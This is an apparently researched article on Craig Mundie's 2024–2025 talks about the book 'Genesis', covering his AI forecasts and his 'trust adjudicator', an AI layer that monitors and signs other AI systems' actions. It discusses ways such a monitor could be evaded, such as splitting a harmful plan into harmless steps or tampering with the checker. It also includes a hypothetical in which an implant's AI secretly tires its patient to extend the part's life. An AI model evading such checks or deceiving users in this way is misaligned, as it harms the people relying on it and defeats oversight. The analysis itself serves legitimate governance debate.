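# Craig Mundie's interviews and public talks on the book "Genesis", 2024–2025

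## The book, the collaboration with Kissinger, and where Mundie spoke

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* is a 2024 book about how people might live alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. Its authors are Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State under Presidents Nixon and Ford; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. It went on sale on 19 November 2024, a year after Kissinger died at 100. Mundie then spent about a year explaining it on stage, on public radio and on podcasts. He discussed what he expects artificial intelligence (AI) to be able to do, how people could keep its behaviour consistent with human values and interests (a problem researchers call alignment), and what governments and companies should do in the meantime.

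Mundie, born in 1949, trained as an electrical engineer and computer scientist. In 1982 he co-founded Alliant Computer Systems, a computer maker, and took it public in 1987, according to *Craig Mundie*, a biography by the podcast Top Traders Unplugged. Alliant filed for bankruptcy in 1992, and Mundie joined Microsoft that year. He stayed for 22 years, as chief technical officer, then chief research and strategy officer, and finally senior adviser to the chief executive. He also sat for eight years on President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Since leaving Microsoft in 2014, he has run a consultancy, Mundie & Associates, and has advised OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He co-chairs a "Track 2" dialogue with China on AI, an unofficial forum whose participants do not speak for their governments.

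### How the book came about

Mundie described his collaboration with Kissinger at length in a March 2026 interview with Kevin Coldiron, Top Traders Unplugged's *The AI Revolution That Will Redefine What It Means to Be Human*. He said they had worked and talked together for "26 odd years", which would put their first meeting in about 1997. Early on, they discussed the personal computer and its spread into homes, cars and media. Kissinger was already comparing it to the printing press and worried that this change was coming much faster.

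AI came into the friendship through an annual conference. Mundie and Schmidt had helped plan the programme and had included a session on AI, which Kissinger attended. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for the *Times of Israel*, says this was the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private yearly gathering of politicians, executives and academics. Kissinger's own recollection fits that date. In a *Newsweek* interview about his first AI book, published in 2021, he said that he had almost skipped the session five years earlier, but Schmidt had persuaded him to stay. According to Mundie, Kissinger was struck by the prospect of machines that would exceed human capabilities. He was then in his nineties and had no technical background, and he spent a year or more educating himself.

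The first result was *The Age of AI* (2021), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kissinger asked Mundie to edit it as the three were finishing. Mundie told him that it was good on the benefits and the risks, but that "it doesn't tell them what to do about it". By then Mundie had his own ideas on the subject, because his work with OpenAI had left him preoccupied with how to deal with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human intellectual ability. The two men discussed those ideas in their regular conversations until Kissinger said it was time for the two of them to write a book. Schmidt joined because he had things to add that the first book had left out.

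The book was finished just after Kissinger's death in November 2023. Little, Brown's announcement, *GENESIS* (2024), presented it as a sequel to *The Age of AI* and dated the three men's work on it to the last year of Kissinger's life. Nearly another year passed before publication, a long time in this field, so Mundie was explaining a book whose main arguments he and his co-authors had settled well before his first audience heard about it.

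Who started the project is slightly less clear than Mundie suggests. *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, a review published by the legal-technology organisation EDRM, says Schmidt and Mundie prodded Kissinger, then 99, into writing it. The two versions may describe the same events, since even in Mundie's account Kissinger proposed the book only after Mundie had complained about the missing remedies and started to supply some. But that account is one participant's recollection, given more than two years after Kissinger's death.

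### What each author brought

Mundie described Kissinger as a strategist and writer trained in philosophy and history, and saw his contribution most clearly in the early parts of the book, which approach AI through historical anecdote and philosophical questions. Schmidt brought continuity with *The Age of AI* and experience from running Google. Mundie had known Schmidt for about 40 years, since Alliant collaborated with Schmidt's then employer, Sun Microsystems, and the two later served together on Obama's science council. Mundie himself addressed the question of what to do, which he had found lacking in the earlier book.

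The title page of Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) lists Eleanor Runde as a collaborator, and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote the foreword. The book opens with a tribute to Kissinger that describes him closely mentoring his two co-authors. Kirkus Reviews' *GENESIS* (2024) called the tribute "worshipful". Coldiron recalled a lighter passage from the tribute, in which Kissinger wants his own computer and the CIA will not let him have one.

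Schmidt's recollections give some independent support to this picture of Kissinger as a late but serious student. He told *Newsweek* that almost the first thing Kissinger said to him was that Google was going to destroy the world. In March 2025 he spoke at the Nixon Library about writing two books with Kissinger. *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025), the Nixon Foundation's account of the talk, describes at length how Kissinger learned a new field in his nineties.

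Mundie described Kissinger's contribution most pointedly on the day the book came out, in an interview with Christopher Salvi (2024) for the *Entrepreneur* article *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence*. "Where are the philosophers?" he said, repeating a question Kissinger often asked. Mundie said that scientists and philosophers had worked side by side in the Renaissance to shape human progress, and that AI calls for the same partnership. This simplifies the history, since they were often the same people. He credited Kissinger with showing him that AI is a human problem as well as a technical one. Salvi, in turn, advised technology executives to bring in philosophers and other thinkers who can help them anticipate the effects of what they build. The published article doesn't cover what the philosophers would decide or what would happen if a company disagreed with them.

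### Where he spoke, and what survives

Schmidt and Mundie appeared together at least twice. On release day they spoke at a lunch in New York for members of the Paley Center's Media Council, announced in the Paley Center for Media's *Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie* (2024). The financier David Rubenstein also interviewed them at the 92nd Street Y, a New York cultural centre. 92NY's *Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie in Conversation with David Rubenstein* lists the topics as why Kissinger gave his last years to AI, what it was like to work with him in his final days, and how AI tests "our relationship with the divine". Both pages are advance notices, so they don't show how the two authors divided the argument or whether they disagreed. Schmidt also toured without Mundie. At Princeton, according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024),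 he called the potential impact of AI bigger than that of the information technology revolution and urged students from many disciplines to work on it. Mundie's solo remarks are therefore best read as his own views, which Schmidt may or may not share in detail.

The other launch events also left little record. Harvard's Belfer Center, a centre for research on science and international affairs, held its seminar off the record, for Harvard staff and students only, according to its *A Conversation with Dr. Craig Mundie*. The next evening Mundie talked with the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, which announced the event in *Genesis* (2024). In December he was the guest of John Hamre, the head of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, for CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024). Three days later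 he appeared in San Francisco with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in the Commonwealth Club's *Craig Mundie with Sam Altman* (2024).

The event pages of CSIS, the Commonwealth Club and the London School of Economics (LSE) all used nearly the same promotional paragraph, in which AI "absorbs data, gains agency, and intermediates between humans and reality". It is easy to mistake for a summary of the talk, and it would be wrong to quote it as something Mundie said there.

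The record improves from January 2025. Benjamin Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises Mundie's talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the objections of two professors, Christopher Summerfield and Philipp Koralus, and Mundie's replies. The objections make it unusually useful, because most of Mundie's other hosts were there to get him to explain his views. Mundie spoke at LSE the day after the Oxford talk, and LSE released a 90-minute recording, LSE's *Genesis* (2025). The podcast listing names Mairéad Pratschke as LSE's other contributor. In February the US public radio programme *Marketplace* published an edited transcript of his conversation with Meghan McCarty Carino, *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025).

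Mundie spoke in Seattle several times. He was at the Elliott Bay Book Company in February, according to Happening Next's *Craig Mundie, GENESIS* (2025). He also spoke at the Allen School, the University of Washington's school of computer science. In April he spoke at a private evening, according to PEN America's *Craig Mundie* (2025). In May he appeared with Jim Heath, president of the Institute for Systems Biology (ISB), where Mundie had served on the board, at an event listed in Town Hall Seattle's *Craig Mundie and Dr. Jim Heath* (2025). ISB published a recording and a summary, *From 'Genesis' to Reality*.

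Mundie's last two appearances were on podcasts in September 2025. Daniel Faggella interviewed him for The Trajectory's *Craig Mundie* (2025) about the governance of artificial general intelligence, AI with at least all the intellectual capabilities of a human mind. 3 Takeaways followed with a 14-minute episode, *AI Will Transform the World* (2025). Its host, Lynn Thoman, posted a full transcript with a warning that it was generated by software and may contain errors.

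| Date | Host | With | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2024 | Paley Center for Media, New York | Eric Schmidt | Announcement only |
| 19 Nov 2024 (published 9 Dec) | *Entrepreneur* | Christopher Salvi | Written summary with quotations |
| No date on the host's page | 92NY, New York | Eric Schmidt, David Rubenstein | Announcement only |
| 21 Nov 2024 | Belfer Center, Harvard | Michael McQuade | Announcement only; off the record |
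| 22 Nov 2024 | Planet Word, Washington | Thomas Friedman | Announcement only |
| 9 Dec 2024 | CSIS, Washington | John Hamre | Announcement only |
| 12 Dec 2024 | Commonwealth Club, San Francisco | Sam Altman | Recording, 60 minutes |
| 29 Jan 2025 | Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Philipp Koralus, Christopher Summerfield | Written summary by Lang |
| 30 Jan 2025 | LSE, London | Mairéad Pratschke | Recording, 91 minutes |
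| 3 Feb 2025 | Marketplace, radio | Meghan McCarty Carino | Edited transcript |
| 26 Feb 2025 | Elliott Bay Book Company, Seattle | Not listed | Announcement only |
| 14 Apr 2025 | PEN America | Private audience | Announcement only |
| 7 May 2025 | Town Hall Seattle | Jim Heath | Written summary and recording |
| 5 Sept 2025 | The Trajectory, podcast | Daniel Faggella | Recording, 37 minutes |
| 30 Sept 2025 | 3 Takeaways, podcast | Lynn Thoman | Full transcript |
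| 25 Mar 2026 | Top Traders Unplugged, podcast | Kevin Coldiron | Full transcript |

### The OpenAI connection

Mundie advised Altman in OpenAI's early years. He told Coldiron that he also talked there with Dario Amodei, who later founded the rival company Anthropic, and that they soon concluded that only an AI could keep another AI under control. The plan Mundie promoted along with the book, an AI layer that checks what other AI systems are about to do, grew from that idea. An earlier profile in Worth, *AI as the New Polymath*, credits him with helping to facilitate Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. In it, he applauded Altman's decision to release the technology to the public while it was "powerful but not yet truly dangerous".

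Publicity for Mundie's talks did not always mention that he advised OpenAI. Planet Word billed him as an "advisor to OpenAI", and CSIS as "OpenAI Advisor". Little, Brown's biography of him, which the Paley Center reused, lists his work for Microsoft, the Cleveland Clinic and various young companies, including some in AI, but omits OpenAI. The Commonwealth Club's billing for 12 December, when Altman joined Mundie on stage, omits it too.

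Bay Area Science (2024) listed the $40 in-person tickets to that event as sold out and directed latecomers to the online stream. The Commonwealth Club released the hour-long conversation as a podcast five days after the event and keeps a video in its archive. Its written pages contain only the promotional paragraph and the speakers' titles, so they don't show whether Altman endorsed any of Mundie's proposals or whether either man mentioned the advisory role on stage.

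Smith suggests in his blog post that the authors' interests may colour their optimism about AI. The concern is fair in Mundie's case, since he was promoting a book on how to govern AI while advising one of the companies that would be governed, and that company's chief executive helped him promote the book. Not all of his positions suit AI companies, however. He told Thoman that society cannot let the developer of each AI system set its rules, which is roughly what happens now. On The Trajectory, by contrast, he made a case that Faggella titled "Industry First, Regulators Later", a position that would suit an AI company much better.

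## What Mundie said AI will be able to do

Mundie's proposals for governing AI rest on a prediction that machines will know and do things that no person or group of people can match. He explained his reasons most fully on Top Traders Unplugged. That episode came out in March 2026, but he probably recorded it in late 2025. He says in it that Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, came out in October a year earlier. He and Coldiron also talk about students who had graduated the week before, which would fit December. If so, the "next few years" in his forecasts start in late 2025, before the AI mathematics of 2026.

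### Speed, senses and breadth

In Mundie's view, engineers have modelled machines largely on the brain and then given them much better hardware. He did not claim that machines learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He said the brain's circuits have a clock rate of about 30 hertz (cycles a second), while computers run at gigahertz (billions of cycles a second). He put the gap at a factor of 10 to the seventh or eighth power. The arithmetic holds, since one gigahertz is about 33 million times 30 hertz and three gigahertz is 100 million times.

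But a clock rate doesn't measure learning speed, because it counts only how often a circuit can take a step, not how much work each step does or how many steps a lesson takes. Mundie touched on one reason when he called the brain "very, very parallel". If learning sped up in line with the clock, a machine could get through 20 years of human education in between six seconds and a minute. Real training takes much longer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and was still training it 11 days later. Machines do have a real advantage in speed, since a model takes in far more text than any person could read.

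Mundie's second reason was that machines have better inputs. People learn mostly through their eyes and ears, which he considered low in resolution and fairly slow, and the eye sends the brain only a partly processed version of what it sees. Cameras can be sharper than eyes, and machines can learn from all the writing and images that people have spent decades digitising. Later in the interview, though, he said AI makes simple mistakes because machines know the physical world only through the records people have given them, whereas a baby touches things and watches them move. Machines therefore have far more recorded material than babies but less direct experience, which weakens his claim that their inputs are better. Mundie expects robot bodies to narrow that gap in experience.

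The reason Mundie gave most often was AI's breadth. He argued that many breakthroughs came from polymaths, people with expertise in several fields, because a single person could combine all that knowledge. Human polymaths usually master only a few fields, while an AI model trains on all of them. The model breaks up what it learns and spreads the pieces around, as he thinks the brain does, instead of keeping it in separate files as a laptop would. It then reassembles the pieces it needs, so it can bring everything it has learned to any question.

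He was making this argument before the book came out. In the Worth profile advertising a 2023 conference, he called this polymathic reasoning the machines' most significant power. On Marketplace he said that even people working together would never equal the machines' breadth.

### Why a team of experts would not keep up

People already pool their knowledge by working in groups, but Mundie argued that even a very large group couldn't match the machine, because the communication required grows as the square of the number of collaborators, while a single mind requires none. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950.

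The formula describes a worst case in which everybody has to talk to everybody else, and large organisations are designed to avoid that. In a hierarchy of 100 people where everyone except the head has one boss, only 99 links are needed. Information still gets lost on the way up, so Mundie is right that a group can't easily combine everything its members know. But the communication a group needs can grow much more slowly than the square of its size.

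One of the biggest AI results of 2026 also came from a team. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the discovery to 10,000 autonomous AI agents, which worked for about 88 hours under the direction of the company's mathematicians.

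The agents all ran on the same model, so each had the breadth that Mundie describes, but they still had to divide the work and share what they found. A group of 10,000 contains nearly 50 million pairs, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If each message had one recipient, at least nine in ten pairs never exchanged a message.

OpenAI's staff managed the agents much as a research director would manage people. They split the agents into groups that worked on different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The result strongly supports Mundie's claim that machines will do what people have not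 managed, in this case for about 90 years. It supports his explanation less, because the agents succeeded as a large organisation and OpenAI did not report whether one agent could have done it alone.

### Discoveries that people cannot follow

Mundie said that if an insight depends on many fields at once, a machine could explain it and people still might not understand why it fits together. "The bad news is we won't understand it all," he told Marketplace. Coldiron connected this to a passage at the start of *Genesis*, in which AI gives people answers to questions nobody had asked. Coldiron also recalled the book's suggestion that universities might become places where people gather to work out what AI has produced.

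Mundie expects AI to find new ways of doing "kind of everything we do", and people to learn from them. His example was the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind first built AlphaGo, which learned from human games and beat the best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Mundie said that within weeks it had tried more games than people had played in all of history, though he gave no figures. It found new ways to play, and human players now study the machines' games for ideas.

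AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can find good ideas that people have missed, without first learning from people. Mundie says people then studied those ideas and played better, so in this case they were able to understand what the machine had found, though only afterwards. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can quickly tell whether a new idea works. Testing a new theory of a disease takes longer because it requires an experiment. Mundie thinks machines will speed up this work by proposing the hypotheses, testing many of them in simulation and eventually using robots to do the laboratory work.

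Mathematics is closer to Go, because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI used another model to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step, which took a further 17 hours. People could therefore know that the result was true before mathematicians had absorbed it, which is close to the split between knowledge and understanding that worries Mundie. People can still understand the central idea, which OpenAI described in a few sentences as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

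Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) published their declaration, which he also signed, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They wrote that solutions used to lead to a long process of talks and simplification, and ideally to a textbook students could follow. They feared that a fast-growing supply of true-or-false answers could destroy that process.

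Mundie thinks some discoveries will be beyond human understanding, while the medallists fear that companies will leave too little time for anyone to do the work of understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He pointed out that some human mathematics is already too large for one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages. He thinks it may take "a village" of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces. His example is also a problem for Mundie's view, since a community may be able to understand a proof that no one person can.

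### From tool to "new species"

Mundie expects AI to pass through three stages in its relationship with people. At first it is a tool, like every earlier invention. The second stage, coexistence, begins as AI gains agency, which he defined for Thoman as the ability to make your own decisions and act on them. He said people will then discover that they have "birthed a new species" that "just isn't biological". The third stage is co-evolution, a long period in which people and machines change together.

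He was less clear about which stage the world is in now. In September 2025 he told Thoman that people were already coexisting with AI. On Top Traders Unplugged he said people were still mostly in the tool stage, but near the end of the conversation he said coexistence was "here". The stages evidently overlap, and he did not say how to tell when one has given way to the next.

Co-evolution is the most radical part of the scheme. Mundie said that human evolution as it has always worked is over, because people now change their environment faster than natural selection can adapt them to it. With AI's help, they could understand their own biology well enough to redesign it. He saw only three possible outcomes for people and machines. In one, either becomes so much more intelligent than the other that their relationship is "irrelevant, immaterial or worse". He equated this with the existential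 threat that people read about. In another, the two live in lasting symbiosis. Mundie wondered whether people should settle for something like their bond with dogs, but preferred the example of pilot fish and whales, whose relationship he called more than a convenience.

The remaining outcome is a hybrid of human and machine. Doctors can already correct some genetic defects and replace lost hearing. Mundie asked what another hundred years of such work might produce, and said that much progress might take only ten years. He expects that something will follow *Homo sapiens* and that people will design it.

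This list omits the possibility that people keep AI as a tool by limiting how much it may decide for itself. Mundie told Thoman that further progress is inevitable, but a more intelligent system does not have to be more independent, because developers and their customers choose how much freedom to give it.

The comparison with a species also has a serious weakness. Species are populations of living things that reproduce, and natural selection has shaped what their members want. Companies design, train, copy and delete AI systems, and any aims those systems have come largely from training. Mundie himself supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. He told Thoman that people control the algorithms and the training material, which gives them a degree of control over AI that they lack over their own brains. He complained to Coldiron that many people talk as if they were victims of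 the machines, although the machines "didn't arrive on a spaceship". If people make AI what it is, calling it another species can draw attention away from the companies responsible for its behaviour.

Mundie could reply that this control exists only "for the time being", as he told Thoman, and that a powerful system acting on its own decisions would be hard to live with, whatever biologists called it. That is a fair defence of the comparison as a warning, but it doesn't show that AI has interests of its own, which people would need to know before treating it as another society they must come to terms with.

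### What he expects, and when

Mundie's practical forecasts are mostly hopeful, and few have a firm date.

| Subject | Forecast | When he made it | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early tests show people how to prevent the diseases they are likely to get | About 2023 | None given |
| Tutoring | Everyone has a personal AI teacher | November 2024, late 2025 | None given |
| Scarcity | No technological reason remains for shortages of energy or food | September 2025 | 30 to 50 years |
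| Junior office jobs | AI displaces entry-level intellectual work | Late 2025 | Already under way |
| Robots | AI gains bodies and experiences the physical world directly | Late 2025 | The next few years |
| Quantum computers | Machines become large enough for practical use | Late 2025 | The end of the decade |
| Fusion | Commercial power arrives | Late 2025 | The next few years |

Mundie's medical forecast follows from his polymath argument. He told Worth that human biology is too complicated for people and always will be, but that machines will eventually have a full model of it. The profile cited AlphaFold, an AI system that has mapped the structures of more than 200 million proteins, though a protein's shape is a small part of how a body works. By late 2025 Mundie was talking about designing diseases out of people. According to ISB, Jim Heath, who shared the stage with him in Seattle,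 described his own laboratory's more modest use of AI to diagnose immunological diseases more accurately and find new targets for treatment.

According to Salvi, Mundie hoped AI could bring Socratic teaching, which works through questions, to students in underserved communities. A year later, he extended this idea to everyone from the youngest age and asked what going to school would then mean.

He said AI will eventually affect every class of human work, but he expects it to make intelligence cheap before robots do the same for physical labour. He therefore thinks junior office staff will suffer before assembly-line workers, because employers can see where AI is heading and don't want to build up a workforce that it will soon replace. As a sign of this, he mentioned graduates of elite universities struggling to find jobs, but he gave no figures and did not consider other causes.

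Coldiron asked who would get the resulting wealth. Mundie answered by comparing AI to electricity. Factory owners first installed one large electric motor to drive the belts and pulleys that a water wheel had turned, and only later realised that they could put a small motor on every machine. He expected AI to spread similarly, with many other people building products on a handful of large models. This is a plausible account of how new businesses might appear, but it doesn't show that the people who lose their jobs will find work in them. Mundie expected the displacement to be "quite severe".

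Mundie told Thoman that within 30 to 50 years there will be no technological reason for today's problems with climate, energy and food to persist, though he added that people might still choose to fight. His forecast is limited to technological causes, so shortages in 2075 would not prove him wrong if politics had caused them.

### Energy as a "red herring"

Mundie was much bolder about the near term. He told Thoman that current concerns about AI's energy use, water use and cost are "complete red herrings" because the problems won't last. On Top Traders Unplugged, he gave fusion as the reason. He expects fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, to arrive commercially "in the next few years", although he said the US government still thinks it is 20 or 30 years away. Yet he also described a serious power shortage in the same interview, saying that a new American power plant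 waits an average of seven years to connect to the grid and that companies are buying gas turbines to run their own data centres.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, takes that shortage seriously. It published its annual assessment, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, in November. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*) and could use about 1,000 a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The agency expects their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*,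 2026).

Fusion companies plan to supply far less power than those AI projects would need. Helion Energy is building a plant in Washington State that it says will supply Microsoft's data centres with 50 megawatts by 2029, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. The AI projects would need a thousand plants of that size. Type One Energy (2026) plans to put fusion power on the grid by 2034. GeekWire reported that a third company, Zap Energy, is now working on a small fission reactor, which splits atoms as existing nuclear plants do, because fission offers a more certain route to an operating power station. Even if Helion meets its deadline, fusion will do almost nothing to relieve the shortage before 2030, though Mundie may still be right that energy will not limit AI for long.

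Mundie also has a personal interest in fusion. His publisher's biography describes him as an investor and adviser in early-stage companies in several fields, including fusion, and Planet Word adds that he advises organisations and governments on fusion. Neither names the companies. He told Coldiron that he was involved in fusion projects, then immediately called commercial fusion "pretty imminent". When he told Thoman's listeners that fusion was a reason not to worry about energy, neither he nor Thoman mentioned his involvement.

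## Using AI to keep AI aligned

Mundie thinks the current ways of keeping AI safe will not work for long. Companies and governments have mostly relied on what they call guidelines and guardrails, which he described to Marketplace as short-term measures. He also did not think it would be enough to examine each model and judge it good or bad. He told Thoman that society asks developers for little more than their best effort, whether they build the large models or the products that run on them. He wants society to agree on requirements and impose them on every system.

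Mundie also said that safety and alignment, which researchers often treat as separate goals, are both matters of trust. On Marketplace, he said that people will have to trust AI as much as they come to trust other humans. That comparison conflates two kinds of trust that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes in *AI and Trust*. Interpersonal trust is what people feel towards someone they know. Social trust is based on reliability and predictability, and lets a passenger board a plane without knowing the pilot. Schneier argues that people often confuse the two and that the companies controlling AI will take advantage of this.

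Mundie's plan is for social trust, though his wording suggests interpersonal trust. He calls the plan a trust architecture. It would combine technical, legal and diplomatic systems, with another AI as the technical core, so that people and countries could rely on AI.

### Why he thinks only AI can do it

Mundie began working with OpenAI in about 2019 and often asked its staff what alignment meant and how they would achieve it. He told Marketplace that "a couple of us" there had decided that governing AI for the long term would take another AI, and he later named Amodei as one of them on Top Traders Unplugged. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so they must have reached this conclusion at least about two years before ChatGPT came out. Mundie admitted that the idea has "some scary aspects", but said it seemed to be the only chance they had. This is his recollection of private conversations,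 and Amodei might not put the point so strongly.

Friedman's September 2025 *New York Times* column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, gives the fullest account of what Mundie built on this idea. Friedman had been discussing the subject with Mundie for a year and calls him a partner in forming the argument, so the column is closer to a joint statement than to independent reporting. Mundie's first principle in the column is "Only AI can regulate AI." Friedman explains that AI is developing too fast, spreading too widely and changing too unpredictably for human oversight. He says that governing a fleet of autonomous drones with 20th-century institutions would be like asking a dog to regulate the New York Stock Exchange.

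Another reason Mundie gave Thoman is that every society has its own rules, and somebody has to reconcile them. He called this a "complex, high-dimensional problem" of the kind that AI handles well and people do not. This argument follows from his view of AI as a polymath.

The stock exchange is a good example of fast regulation without AI. US exchanges halt trading automatically if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. People chose that rule, and a simple program can apply it faster than any person could. The need for speed is therefore a reason to automate oversight, but not to use AI for it. Mundie's proposal needs AI because many decisions call for judgement that a fixed rule can't supply, but it is also hardest to establish that an AI is reliable when it makes such judgements.

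### Amodei's constitution and Mundie's shared layer

Amodei and Mundie developed the idea differently. Amodei's company, Anthropic, uses AI to supervise AI when it trains its Claude models to follow a written constitution. In the method it first described in 2022, a model judges draft answers against written principles, and the company uses those judgements in training. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026, which gives the reasons for Claude's values as well as stating them. The company gave the highest priority to safety, mainly meaning that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI.

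Mundie told Top Traders Unplugged that Amodei was trying to build this capability "into his own AI", whereas he had spent five or six years on how AIs could help govern all the others. A constitution shapes what one company's model is inclined to do, while Mundie's layer would check what any developer's model was about to do. The layer would cover developers with a bad constitution or none, but only if they installed it. The two methods could also be used together, as a bank both trains its staff and hires auditors.

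Amodei shares part of Mundie's diagnosis. Fortune reported that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies regulating themselves. It also reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had resigned. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He was writing about himself and the organisation, not Claude, but a company under pressure can also rewrite its model's constitution. Mundie's objection to leaving the rules to each developer applies even to a developer that takes them seriously.

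### How the trust adjudicator would work

Mundie calls the shared layer a trust adjudicator. In Friedman's account, the United States, China and any other willing countries would put one inside every AI-enabled system they build. It would work as follows:

1. A person or a machine proposes an action.
2. Before the system can act, the adjudicator checks the action against the written laws of the host country, which is the country where the system is being used, wherever its maker is based.
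3. If no written law applies, the adjudicator consults *doxa*, a Greek term for the beliefs that a community shares about right conduct, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life.
4. The adjudicator allows the action or blocks it.

*Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, which Joly MacFie posted to a mailing list for internet researchers, includes a more technical spoken description of the adjudicator. MacFie does not identify the speaker, but it was probably Mundie, since the passage is about engineering. The speaker describes the adjudicator as a wrapper around an existing AI that monitors the AI's inputs and proposed outputs and signs the outputs it permits. A digital signature is a code that other machines can verify, so a motor or a bank's computer could reject any instruction without one. The speaker does not spell out this last step, but the signature would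 block forbidden outputs only if machines rejected unsigned instructions.

The rules would come from "a giant curated wiki". Each country would have its own page and choose people to fill it in, without negotiating the contents with anyone. This is a clever answer to the objection that the United States and China will never agree on values. They would need to agree only on the system that applies the rules, which would use each country's own rules within its borders.

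A wrapper of this kind could still miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps. For example, an AI might order ordinary chemicals from ten suppliers, and each order would pass if the adjudicator checked it separately. To catch the plan, the adjudicator would have to track the AI's past actions and perhaps what other systems were doing, which would make it more powerful and more intrusive.

Mundie told Marketplace in February 2025 that "some of us" had built at least prototypes to show how an AI could do this job. He did not say who had built them, what they could do or how well they had worked.

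### A Chinese hip in an American patient

Friedman uses the example of an artificial hip to explain why an adjudicator is needed. You break your hip, and your surgeon says that the best replacement is made in China and contains Chinese AI, which constantly learns about your body and uses the data to improve how you walk. Friedman would refuse the implant unless he knew that the United States and China had agreed to put a common ethical system into all such devices.

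Mundie does not apply the adjudicator's steps to the hip example. The cases below and the assumptions about US law are invented to show how those steps would apply.

| What the implant proposes | US law | Doxa | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffen the joint as the patient climbs stairs | Permits it | Not needed | Allowed |
| Send the patient's movements to the maker in China without consent | Forbids it | Not needed | Blocked |
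| Secretly make walking tiring, so that the patient walks less and the part lasts longer | Silent | Against honesty and fairness | Blocked |

The stairs example is the easiest case legally but perhaps the hardest to engineer. The implant would adjust itself many times during a single step, and the adjudicator would have to approve each change almost instantly. Blocking a change halfway up the stairs could also make the patient fall. Because doing nothing can be dangerous with a physical device, the designers would need to specify a safe state for the implant to return to, which Friedman doesn't discuss.

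The patient would also have to trust the adjudicator, which would presumably arrive inside the hip implant from the same Chinese factory. If the manufacturer can hide a harmful function in the implant, it may be able to tamper with the adjudicator too. American inspectors would need to examine the chip and its software and be sure that later updates had not changed them. The AI could not give inspectors that access, but an agreement between governments could.

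### Whose laws, and whose doxa?

The laws Friedman mentions are easy to agree on, since murder, theft and fraud are illegal in every major economy. Applying them is harder. Moving money out of an account is theft or an ordinary bill payment depending on whether the owner agreed to it, and a machine may not have that information. A court can spend months finding out, and the losing side can appeal, but Friedman doesn't describe any way to appeal the adjudicator's decisions.

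Laws also overlap. The speaker in MacFie's post suggests pages for "Europe rules, or French rules", but a device in Paris has to obey both, just as one in Texas has to obey state and federal law. Somebody would have to decide which rules take priority before the adjudicator could use them. A similar problem arises across borders if the hip implant's data goes to a server in Shanghai, because the implant would follow US rules while an AI on the server would presumably follow Chinese ones.

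Unjust laws are a more serious problem. Mundie told Marketplace that authoritarian governments may see AI as "the greatest thing ever" for keeping track of their people. Suppose such a government requires every phone to report its owner for attending a protest. The adjudicator would find a written law and approve the report without consulting doxa, which it uses only where no law applies. Friedman also writes that every action must pass a "universal threshold for safety, ethics and human well-being", which might block the report, but he doesn't explain what happens when the threshold conflicts with a national law.

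A summary of another interview from that June contains a possible solution. In *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, Mundie (2025) proposed judging behaviour by natural law as well as by written law and doxa. Natural law traditionally means moral principles that bind people whatever their governments enact, so it could overrule the protest law if Mundie ranked it higher. But the participants would then have to agree on the natural law before each country wrote its own page.

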